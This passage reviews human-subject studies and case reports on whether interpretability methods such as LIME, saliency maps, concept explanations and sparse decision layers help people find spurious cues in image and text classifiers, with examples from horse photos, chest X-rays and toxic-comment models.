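LIME helped the students identify the classifier's problem more than it helped them notice that there was one. Seventeen students already distrusted the classifier after seeing its predictions. Twelve had guessed by then that it might be relying on snow, but they had other guesses too. After seeing LIME's explanations, the students were much more certain that the classifier was relying on snow.

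The study had no control group, so a second look at the photographs, or the repeated question, may have changed some minds. It also had no sound classifier. After LIME, 24 of 27 students distrusted the faulty one, but students who had simply become warier of all classifiers would have given the same answers. Noticing a defect means telling faulty models from sound ones, which we can measure as

P(reject | faulty model) − P(reject | sound model)

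and the study provides only the first term.

The bug also suited LIME, because snow covers large, separate areas of a photograph and both mistakes among the ten photographs suggested that snow was the cause. The faulty classifier was a linear model over learned features, but the students never saw its weights, so we can't tell from the study whether seeing them would have helped too.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the newsgroup classifier that relied partly on the word "Posting" with a better one, the same classifier retrained on posts with many of the misleading words removed. The original was about five percentage points more accurate on held-out posts, but on web pages from other sources it got 57.3% right and the retrained one got 69.0%. Crowd workers saw explanations of up to six posts from both classifiers, and most picked the retrained one. They did best with LIME and a varied selection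 of posts, but they also did well with a simple method that removes words one by one until the prediction changes. The workers knew they had to pick one of the two, which is easier than noticing a defect in a single model.

Other workers repaired the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people started, and after each retraining, every new classifier went to five more people. Three rounds took about 11 minutes of work per classifier and removed around 200 words, and the result was much more accurate on the separate web pages. The workers didn't need to know any machine learning. Someone who recognises a bad cue in text can name the word and delete it everywhere, unlike with an image patch.

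### Rating faulty dog classifiers

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The researchers recruited them through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the breed the model predicted, and a saliency map made with the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated whether the model was ready for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

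One model had no fault. The others had a randomised top layer, had been trained on random labels, relied on the background, or had to classify breeds missing from their training data. The testers firmly rejected all the faulty models except the one that relied on the background, but they did so because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely more on maps in a field where they cannot judge the labels themselves.

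The model that relied on backgrounds is therefore the best test of the maps. In training, every beagle appeared in front of a canyon and every Chihuahua in front of a blue sky. The test photographs used the same backgrounds, so the model presumably predicted most breeds correctly. The table gives the average ratings.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
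| Relies on background | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With the gradient and SmoothGrad, people rated the faulty model more than 1.5 points lower than the sound one. Adebayo and colleagues still describe these participants as uncertain, because the ratings varied widely and some people recommended the faulty model. With integrated gradients, people rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one. Yet integrated gradients had matched the background mask better than the other two methods in the tests with planted bugs, so a good match evidently doesn't guarantee that people will notice the problem.

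Everyone in this study saw maps, so we cannot tell how much the maps contributed. For example, a Chihuahua in front of an artificial blue sky may look suspicious even without a map.

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants, ranging from machine-learning researchers to 52 people with no knowledge of the field. The researchers told a randomly chosen group in advance that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw predictions with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the most influential training images, or, in the control group, no explanation. They rated the models on the same scale, and the table shows the median ratings.

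| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that was warned about spurious signals and given TCAV explanations rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. The group that was warned but given no explanation still gave it a 4.

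The medians of 2 for TCAV and 3 for SmoothGrad are weak evidence that TCAV works better, because in both told groups the faulty model's median was one point below the sound model's. People with TCAV gave both models lower ratings, so they may have been stricter without being better at telling the models apart, and medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle whether they were.

Ratings of this kind may underestimate what people notice. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Someone who gave a rating of 4 may therefore still have noticed the bug.

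### Predicting a model from its decision layer

In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested whether people can predict what a model will do from a few of the features in its decision layer. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they showed crowd workers five features that the layer uses to recognise the class. Workers saw each feature as a synthetic image with its weight, but did not see the name of the class. They then picked which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model assigned the highest probability of the class.

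There were 1,000 tasks with a sparse layer and 1,000 with a dense one. Up to five workers answered each task, and a vote weighted by their confidence decided the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 33.33%.

| Tasks | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.61 | 63.02 |
| Correct photograph belongs to the class | 44.02 | 72.22 |
| Correct photograph belongs to another class | 30.64 | 57.33 |

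The bottom row matters most for debugging. It covers cases where the photograph the model scored highest for the class showed something else. People with the sparse layer still chose that photograph more often than not, so they could partly anticipate the model's mistakes. They did not know which class it was, so they could not have relied on prior knowledge of it.

This study found that people can predict a model's behavior better from a sparse layer than from a dense one. It did not compare sparse layers with LIME or saliency maps.

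Even the comparison with the dense layer measures more than how readable the features are. Five features are a fair sample of the sparse layer's 39 or so per class, but too few to represent the dense layer's 2,048. Wong and colleagues drew the five only from features with more than 5% of the largest weight, but a dense layer spreads its evidence over so many features that even someone who understood all five perfectly would probably have done worse with it. This is an advantage of sparsity, but it doesn't mean the individual features were easier to understand.

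The 63% accuracy was also measured under favourable conditions. It is for a small panel, and a single worker would probably do worse. The network was adversarially trained, which makes synthetic images easier to read. The three photographs differed clearly in how strongly the model associated them with the class. The best one was in the top 0.01% of the test set, and the others were below the 99th percentile. No task involved judging whether the model had a bug.

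People who can read a linear model's weights may still fail to find its mistakes. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people struggled to debug linear models of house prices even though they could see the coefficients. The inputs of a house-price model are presumably easier to understand than learned features.

### Predicting a model from maps and concepts

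In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether saliency maps help people predict a model's output. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers, 723 of whom passed the screening. Each worker went through three rounds. In each round, they studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, a saliency map for each image. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps at this stage matters because a visible map could give away the predicted class, which would raise the score without teaching anyone how the model works.

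They measure the usefulness of an explanation after K training images by

Utility(K) = P(person with explanations predicts the output) / P(person without explanations predicts the output)

A value of 1 means the explanation made no difference. Another group saw maps that highlight conspicuous parts of a picture without using the model, to test whether people do better simply because a map makes them look more carefully.

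The workers had to predict the outputs of one of three models. The first was a biased husky and wolf classifier like the one in the LIME study. The second distinguished the leaves of two plant families, a task too hard for people without training. The third was an ImageNet network that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. In the two animal tasks, half of the model predictions that workers saw were wrong, so knowing the correct animal did not help them predict the model's output.

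*CRAFT* (2022) extends this test to explanations made of concepts. It cuts images into crops and collects their activations at one layer in a matrix A. It then looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, such that

A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is the direction of one concept in the activations, and U contains the strength of each concept in each crop. To estimate a concept's importance, the method varies its strength and measures how much the model's output changes. People see the crops that best represent the most important concepts. In the full version, they also see where each concept appears in an image. The table shows people's average accuracy (%) over the three rounds.

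| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Maps that ignore the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| ACE | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT, concepts and locations | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

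On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 points and the full version of CRAFT by about 33. CRAFT's concepts without locations did only slightly better than Grad-CAM, so much of CRAFT's lead came from showing both what the model responds to and where that appears in the image. On leaves, CRAFT was one point ahead of SmoothGrad, which is too little to matter, since even the maps that ignore the model changed accuracy by up to four points. ACE, an older concept method, did worse than several saliency maps on both tasks, so concept methods are not better than saliency maps in general.

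No explanation helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that saliency maps failed here because they show where to look but not what to look for. A map may highlight the ears of both foxes without revealing whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour. Their evidence is that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But this evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differ in other ways.

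The CRAFT results make this hypothesis less convincing. Concepts are supposed to show people what to look for, but people who saw them predicted the fox network's outputs less accurately than people who saw no explanation. The concepts may have been too coarse to separate such similar animals, or 15 training images may have been too few for people to learn the rule.

The usual pixel-deletion tests would not have predicted which maps help people. Colin and colleagues found that, on the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods scored among the best on such a test.

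CRAFT comes closest of these experiments to directly comparing the two approaches, but it gets its concepts by factorising a network's activations, not from a sparse decision layer. Its figures for saliency maps are identical to those of Colin and colleagues, so it evidently compares new participants with people from the earlier study. Any difference between the two groups of crowd workers could have affected the results.

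### Saying what a model relies on

Sixt and colleagues asked people which attributes a model uses. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, built from eight blocks. Leg position defined the species, but in the training pictures the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also related to it. Because the researchers could change one attribute at a time, they could measure how much each affected the model. Leg position had the strongest effect, followed by colour and shape. Background and posture had no consistent effect.

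Participants saw one of three displays. The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the model's score. Another showed concepts from a matrix factorisation, with the relevant regions highlighted. The last showed counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture altered to raise or lower its score.

The counterfactuals come directly from the model's decision layer. The network computes features z and a score w·z + b. Moving the features to z + αw changes the score by αw·w, and because the network is invertible, running it backwards turns the changed features into a picture. Ordinary networks such as ResNet-50 have no exact inverse.

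Of the 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers. They judged whether each attribute was relevant to the model, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Used by the model | Sorted pictures | Concepts | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 85.9 | 45.8 | 100.0 |
| Animal colour | yes | 59.2 | 32.2 | 82.3 |
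| Block shape | yes | 93.0 | 32.2 | 90.3 |
| Background | no | 95.8 | 18.6 | 79.0 |
| Posture | no | 70.4 | 32.2 | 71.0 |
| All | | 80.8 | 32.2 | 84.5 |

People shown the concepts got only about 32% of their answers right, which is worse than guessing. The highlighted regions often covered the entire animal, so they could not show whether the model used its colour, shape or legs. A saliency map would have the same problem, but Sixt and colleagues did not test one.

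Part of the failure may be specific to these concepts, which came from a layer about halfway through the network and had a correlation of only 0.21 to 0.34 with the score. Features in a sparse decision layer have a known effect on the score, but people who interpret them from highlighted patches could also confuse colour with shape.

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted pictures overall. They made the colour bias much easier to find, but they also changed the background very slightly, and some people concluded that the background mattered. Even with an exact explanation of a linear layer, people can therefore wrongly conclude that a feature matters when they have to judge which differences are large enough to count.

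Any explanation should be compared with a strong baseline, such as the sorted pictures, because someone who looks at 50 well-organised predictions can find many biases without an explanation, but not all. In *Two4Two* (2021), a pilot with the same kind of pictures and slightly different biases, only 43% of 30 people found the colour bias from example pictures and predictions.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

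Some recent studies collect people's opinions of an explanation instead of testing what they can do with it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) showed 65 graduate students gradient maps from three versions of a network, each trained differently. The students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. High trust is good only if the model is reliable, and the study planted no bug to test whether the maps would lower students' trust in a faulty model.

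Other studies test whether people understand the individual concepts. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 people looked at the ten images that activated each concept most strongly and judged whether the concept was interpretable. Some saw the images with the relevant regions marked, and others saw them unmarked. *ConEx* (2026) asked 58 people to match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates from the same class and to describe it in a word or two, then measured how similar their descriptions were. However, people can agree on a wrong name, particularly if they all see only the examples that activate the concept most strongly.

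*SketchXplain* (2026) showed the same 176 people both saliency maps and concept-based sketches. Its model scores facial movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow, and uses the scores to recognise one of six expressions. The sketches emphasise the movements that matter. People saw each picture for a fraction of a second and named the expression. With more viewing time, their answers agreed more often with the model's label for every kind of picture except saliency maps. At a thirtieth of a second, they did better with the sketch than with the original photograph.

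But the saliency maps were shown without the photograph underneath, and people in a smaller interview study generally found them unhelpful in that form. The researchers left out the photograph because people could otherwise have read the expression from it. An engineer would normally see both. The task also measures how quickly people can identify a label from a picture, which the researchers distinguish from predicting what the model would do. Someone can easily recognize "happy" from a sketch of a smile without knowing why the model chose that label.

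### What a fair comparison still lacks

None of these experiments compared a group debugging a faulty model with saliency maps or LIME against a group debugging the same model with a sparse decision layer. To run such a test, researchers would have to plant the bug in the learned features, so that it remains when the decision layer is replaced, and confirm that both the dense and the sparse model have it. Including a sound model would let them measure how often each explanation leads people to reject a model without good reason.

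The choice of photographs could affect which method comes out ahead, because saliency maps have the advantage when the spurious cue is in the photograph and the sparse layer has it when the cue is absent. The experiment would need both kinds of photograph, and the participants should not know what kind of cue to expect.

The groups should also receive similar amounts of material. Sixt and colleagues gave everyone 50 images, but a sparse layer with 20 features per class and several example images per feature can take longer to read than a few maps. One control group should see only sorted predictions, and another should see explanations unrelated to the model. Everyone should then predict the model's outputs on new inputs, judge whether the model is defective and name the defect, with a separate score for each task.

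The groups would have to be larger than the 27 students in the husky and wolf study. Researchers need about 80 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 60% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level. Studies with crowd workers need not be expensive. Sixt and colleagues estimated in 2022 that comparing one explanation with their baseline would cost around £1,400, and Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at $50. Professional engineers would cost more, but they are the people who would use these tools.

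## Bugs found in models trained on ordinary data

Researchers have also applied these methods to models trained on ordinary data, where nobody had planted a bug. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse autoencoder probes to find the wrong labels and the full-stop cue. Such cases show that a method can reveal something its users did not already know, but they don't show how many bugs the same search missed. A team that reports three bugs may have found all of a network's faults or a small fraction of them. Researchers also rarely publish searches that find nothing.

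Nobody knows in advance which bugs a model trained on ordinary data has, so a claimed bug needs independent evidence. The most direct test is to change the suspected cue, leave the rest of the input alone, and check whether the output changes. A network may react to any unusual edit, so a control, such as an equally large change elsewhere in the image, makes the evidence stronger.

### A copyright tag and a padded border

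Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small image patches and passes them to a linear model. On horses, the neural network had an average precision of 81.6% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5%, so the test scores gave no reason to suspect either.

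The team explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which makes a saliency map by passing the class score back through the model. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (z_ij / Σₘ z_mj) Rⱼ

The maps highlighted the horse and its rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags in the years the benchmark had been in use.

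Editing the photographs confirmed the diagnosis. When the researchers erased the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These are single examples, but across the test photographs this classifier also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses when a tag was present.

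Comparing photographs that happen to contain a cue with others that do not gives weaker evidence than editing the cue in a photograph. The Fisher vector classifier and the neural network both recognised horses more often when the picture contained a hurdle. According to the LRP maps, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdle, whereas the network relied on the horse and rider, which these photographs tend to show from the front in mid-jump. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not erase the hurdles, so this explanation depends on the maps being accurate.

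The neural network had a bug too. The researchers missed it when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand, which is one of the few documented cases of such a miss. They found it only when they clustered the maps with SpRAy, which picked out a group of aeroplane photographs whose maps highlighted the top and bottom borders. The network needs square images, so the preprocessing code had extended each photograph by repeating its edge pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually added plain strips of blue.

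The team tested the diagnosis by extending the photographs in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and strips of a random colour lowered it more than strips of sky blue. In pictures without aeroplanes, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. The different fillings serve as controls for one another, so the evidence for this bug is better than the evidence for the copyright tag bug.

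The maps already contained the evidence, but people who looked at them one by one missed it. Clustering the maps doesn't reliably solve this problem, since Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with groups of very unequal size.

### Markers on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The usual training data combined about 400 positive images, many of them cropped from scientific publications, with more than 112,000 negative images from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label.

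The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain, and this drop, rather than an explanation, was the first evidence of a problem. DeGrave and colleagues then ruled out some other causes, such as differences in how the two datasets defined a positive case. They also tried a logistic regression on 1,024 frozen features from a network trained only on ImageNet, and the gap between the two test sets was no smaller. Those features were not learned from X-rays, so the linear model evidently picked up the shortcuts from the contaminated training data by itself. Sparse decision layers are also linear models fitted to frozen features, so they may pick up shortcuts in the same way.

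Saliency maps suggested what the shortcuts were. DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images, here X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image corners, the diaphragm, the shoulders and the laterality markers, which are letters that show the patient's left or right side.

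This kind of map does not show what in a highlighted corner the network responds to, so the researchers trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The generative network changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease would, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class.

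Finally, they edited the suspected cues by hand. The table gives the resulting change in the network's predicted log odds of COVID-19 and the equivalent change in the odds.

| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Marker from a negative image placed on a positive one | −5.63 | divided by about 280 |
| Marker from a positive image placed on a negative one | +13.85 | multiplied by about a million |
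| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | multiplied by about 700 |

As a control, each edit was repeated with 1,000 random patches of the same size. By the published p-values, none of the random patches had as strong an effect as the first edit, and only four did for each of the others. This is unusually good evidence that the markers and shoulders can change a prediction, but it comes from a handful of images, so it does not show how often they decide the outcome.

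Testing on another hospital's images can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either is also correlated with COVID-19 at the new hospital, a network that uses it will still score well.

Some cues in X-rays, such as sharpness and contrast, have no location for a saliency map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers called shortcut detectives, each of which tests a dataset for one kind of shortcut. They could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and by contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A network trained on COVIDx could therefore use these shortcuts, but the result doesn't show that any particular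 network does. A year into the pandemic, a review found hardly any radiology models fit for clinical use, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Identity words in toxic comments

The best-supported discovery made with a sparse decision layer comes from a 2021 study by Wong and colleagues of two BERT models that detect toxic comments. Researchers already knew that the first, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of identity groups as a sign of toxicity. The second, Debiased-BERT, had been trained to remove this bias.

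Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse layer to each model and made word clouds for the features it used. For Toxic-BERT, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for features that count towards toxicity. Such words made up only 7.5% for the original dense layer, even when Wong and colleagues included the ten features with the largest weights, so someone reading that layer could easily have missed the bias. Measuring the bias in the original model had required comments labeled by identity group, which the word clouds did not need.

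This was a rediscovery, but the result for Debiased-BERT was new. Identity words were no longer prominent among the features that count towards toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that count against it. The new training had apparently reversed the bias rather than removing it.

Wong and colleagues tested this with the edit described earlier, adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had classified correctly. The sparse model then labeled 74.4% of them non-toxic and the original Debiased-BERT labeled 62.2% non-toxic, so the finding also holds for the model that people use.

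The 62.2% may include comments that the original model misclassified before the edit. On the balanced test set, the model with the dense layer was 91.6% accurate and the model with the sparse layer was 87.6% accurate. If the comments came from that set, these accuracies mean that the original model misclassified at most about 22% of them, so the added word accounts for at least 40 of the 62 percentage points.

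It is less clear how much of the effect is due to the word's meaning, because Wong and colleagues did not add a neutral word for comparison. Any extra word at the end of a short comment might change the score slightly, and a small change was enough to cross the 0.5 threshold. In their three published examples, the toxicity score fell from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49. However, the word clouds had predicted the direction of the change, so an accident is unlikely.

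### Patterns shared by ImageNet classes

Images have no words to count, so Wong and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe the features of an ImageNet classifier. The researchers picked 1,000 pairs of classes that shared a feature with a substantial weight for both. For each pair, workers saw the three images from each class that activated the feature most strongly. They said whether all six images shared a pattern, described it in a few words, and judged for each class whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings. Wong and colleagues counted a pattern in the surroundings as a spurious correlation.

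Workers recognised a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one. They also judged a smaller fraction of the sparse layer's patterns to be spurious. This could mean the sparse layer relies less on surroundings, or it could mean the sparse layer omits some of the surroundings the dense layer uses. If it omits them, an engineer who inspected only the sparse layer would miss real bugs in the original network.

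Two of the patterns were a chain-link fence, which counted towards "ballplayer", and water, which counted towards "snorkel". The researchers selected photographs from other classes, marked regions by hand and blended in fences or water from online pictures. These edits consistently changed the sparse model's prediction but changed the dense model's only in some cases.

These edits show that a fence or water can cause a wrong prediction, at least in the sparse model. But Wong and colleagues give only examples. They don't report a success rate over a random sample of photographs or include a control, such as a brick wall in place of the fence. The evidence is therefore weaker than for the toxic comments, especially for the original network.

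### Tracing an error to one feature

A sparse layer can also help an engineer who starts from a mistake. Suppose that the model predicts class p for an image whose correct class is l. Wong and colleagues score each feature by how much it favours the wrong class:

γₖ = (W_pk − W_lk) hₖ(x)

Setting feature k to zero reduces the lead of p over l by exactly γₖ. If the wrong class p leads the correct class l by 1.5 points, and feature k adds 3 points to p and 1 point to l, γₖ is 2. Removing the feature puts the correct class ahead by half a point.

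In more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's errors, setting one feature to zero produced the correct prediction. The same was true of 26% of the errors (5,673 images) made by the adversarially trained network in the following study.

They then asked whether people could see why the feature had been active. Crowd workers saw 1,330 of these images without the correct or predicted label. Next to each image were synthetic pictures of two features. One feature favoured the correct class, and the other was either the feature blamed for the error or a random one. The table gives the share of images for which workers thought the blamed or random feature matched the image, and the share for which they thought it matched better than the feature for the correct class.

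| Feature shown | Matches the image (%) | Better match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed for the error | 70.7 | 60.1 |
| Random | 16.6 | 10.6 |

In one example, the pattern "red tips" led the model to predict "maracas". Wong and colleagues suggest adding training pictures of maracas without red tips, though they did not test this.

The random feature is a weak control because most of the 2,048 features have little to do with any given image, while the blamed feature has to be strongly active to cause the error. Workers might have recognised any other strongly active feature just as often. A fairer control would have been another active feature that didn't affect the prediction.

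The repair percentages also do not show that the deleted features are spurious. The repair requires knowing the correct label, and it always works when γₖ is larger than the lead and no third class comes out ahead. A sensible feature can meet this condition when two classes are nearly tied, and deleting it for all images could cause new errors in the class that depends on it. The method does give the engineer a specific feature to investigate.

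Feature lists can also suggest which classes the model will confuse. Wong and colleagues found that the model confused pairs of ImageNet classes more often when the classes shared more features. The adversarially trained network often confused piers with suspension bridges, at rates of 16% in one direction and 24% in the other, and its sparse layer uses several of the same features for both. This correlation may arise because similar-looking classes tend both to share features and to be hard to tell apart.

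### Swapping words to change the sentiment

Wong and colleagues also used a sentiment classifier's features to choose which word to change in a sentence. Their procedure finds a word in the sentence that is also in the positive word cloud of a feature contributing to the prediction, and replaces it with a random word from that feature's negative word cloud. If the feature has a negative weight, the procedure swaps the two word clouds. In one example, changing "something likable about the marquis" to "something irritating about the marquis" lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.34.

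Such swaps reversed the sparse model's prediction in 73.1% of cases, while swaps chosen from the dense layer's features reversed the dense model's prediction in 52.2%. Both figures cover only sentences for which each layer's features yielded a possible swap, so the difference is not due to testing the layers on different sentences.

The experiment is evidence that the word clouds describe the sparse layer's features well enough to predict the effect of an edit. It did not reveal a bug, because a good sentiment classifier should change its prediction when "likable" becomes "irritating". To find a bug this way, an engineer would have to look for swaps that change the prediction but not the meaning.

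### Weights and heat maps together

In Wong and colleagues' image studies, crowd workers had to guess which part of a picture activated a feature. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) object that six pictures from two classes can still have several things in common. They therefore choose features using the decision layer and use heat maps to show where each feature is active.

They also object that the earlier method works only on adversarially trained networks, not standard ones. This is wrong about the search for shared patterns, which Wong and colleagues ran on a standard ResNet-50, though it does hold for their study of errors.

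Singla and Feizi start from the dense layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They score the importance of feature k for class c as

IV_ck = W_ck × (average of hₖ over images that the network assigns to c)

A feature's importance is its average contribution to the class score. A feature with a moderate weight therefore ranks above one with a large weight if the first is usually much more active. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, the researchers took the five most important features.

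Five crowd workers judged whether each feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. They saw five images that strongly activated the feature, the same images with heat maps, and versions altered to activate the feature even more. The altered versions help when a heat map is ambiguous. In one example, the heat map covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, but the alteration amplified only the wires. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, and they affected 93 classes. For the classes "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

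Singla and Feizi checked whether the judgements hold for more than five images. For each feature, they took the 65 training images of the class that activated it most and compared the heat maps of the top five with those of the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers thought both sets of heat maps focused on the same thing. This suggests that the names apply beyond the most extreme examples, but 65 images are only about 5% of a class.

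To find out whether other networks use these cues, they added noise where the heat map was bright:

x′ = x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here z is random Gaussian noise, m is the heat map with values from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. With σ = 0.25, a person can still easily recognise the picture. Without noise, a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points. Adding noise to any one region of the bird, such as its head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points.

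This test is closer to an intervention than a heat map alone is, and the noise on the bird serves as a control. But that noise covers only the head, so the network could still recognise the drake from its body. Accuracy might fall much more if noise covered the whole bird. The masks also differ in size, which changes the total amount of noise, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they made the amounts equal.

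In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some region of the object. This criterion is lenient because it compares the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging part of the object. Across all the classes, noise on spurious regions lowered the accuracy of each of four standard networks about as much as noise on objects did. These networks evidently depend a good deal on an object's surroundings, though not more than on the object itself.

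Salient ImageNet is unusual in giving some indication of what its search missed. The fourth and fifth most important features were spurious more often than the first three, so Singla and Feizi expect that examining more than five features would reveal more bugs. They also warn that their method may miss cues without a definite location, such as gender. In 2026, Zaigrajew and colleagues reused the procedure to look for biases using generated images, and they report finding ones similar to those that gradient-based methods reveal.

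### Spurious cues from concept circuits

All of these searches depend on a person to decide which cues are spurious. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate this decision for vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence. They use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts a block's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the network's computation instead of reconstructing activations. In a cross-layer transcoder, the latents of one layer also help to predict the outputs of later layers.

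Each latent s adds a direction d_s,l to the output of layer l, and each latent t is active when its input points in a direction e_t. The strength of the connection from s to t is

w_st = ⟨Σ_l d_s,l , e_t⟩

where the sum runs over the layers between them. Like the weights of a decision layer, these weights are the same for every image. Chen and colleagues call the resulting network of connections a global concept circuit.

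To look for spurious cues, they pick the latent with the most influence on a class. They then examine the latents that feed into it, sorted by the size of the connecting weight and by how often the two are active together on images of the class.

| | Rarely active together | Often active together |
|---|---|---|
| **Large weight** | spurious | causal |
| **Small weight** | – | not discriminative |

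In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the rule identified graffiti as a spurious cue for "freight car" and a bird feeder as a spurious cue for "hummingbird". Both results agree with earlier findings by other researchers, which supports the rule. Chen and colleagues did not erase the graffiti or add a bird feeder to another picture, so they did not test whether these cues cause the network's predictions.

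The rule is likely to miss the most harmful spurious cues, because they tend to be common in pictures of the class, such as water around drakes. A latent for water would have a large weight and would often be active together with the latent for the bird, so the rule would classify it as causal. Chen and colleagues combine images from three datasets to reduce the bias of any one of them, but in most collections, photographs of ducks show water.

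The rule that Chen and colleagues use to find spurious cues can also raise false alarms. It looks for large weights between unrelated latents, but they point out that such latents may rarely be active together. As with probe coefficients, researchers need to test whether such a weight has an effect.

They do provide such a test for the strongest connections in general. They rank these connections by multiplying each weight by how often the two latents are active together, then replace the ten highest-ranked latents for a class with their average values and measure accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes.

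| Network | Unchanged | Ten random latents replaced | Ten highest-ranked latents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The highest-ranked latents clearly matter to the predictions. But the test provides little evidence about spurious cues such as the graffiti or the bird feeder, because the ranking favours latents that are often active together, while the rule for spurious cues selects latents that are rarely active together.

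Chen and colleagues also tried to remove a spurious correlation, using a dataset of birds in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. They listed the latents that mattered for pictures with water backgrounds and the latents that mattered for pictures with land backgrounds. Latents on both lists presumably describe the birds, so they replaced each latent that appeared on only one list with its average value. Accuracy rose from 48% to 71% on waterbirds over land and fell from 98% to 95% on landbirds over land. The same procedure with an ordinary sparse autoencoder reached only 53% on waterbirds over land, and replacing random active latents lowered the accuracy to 22%.

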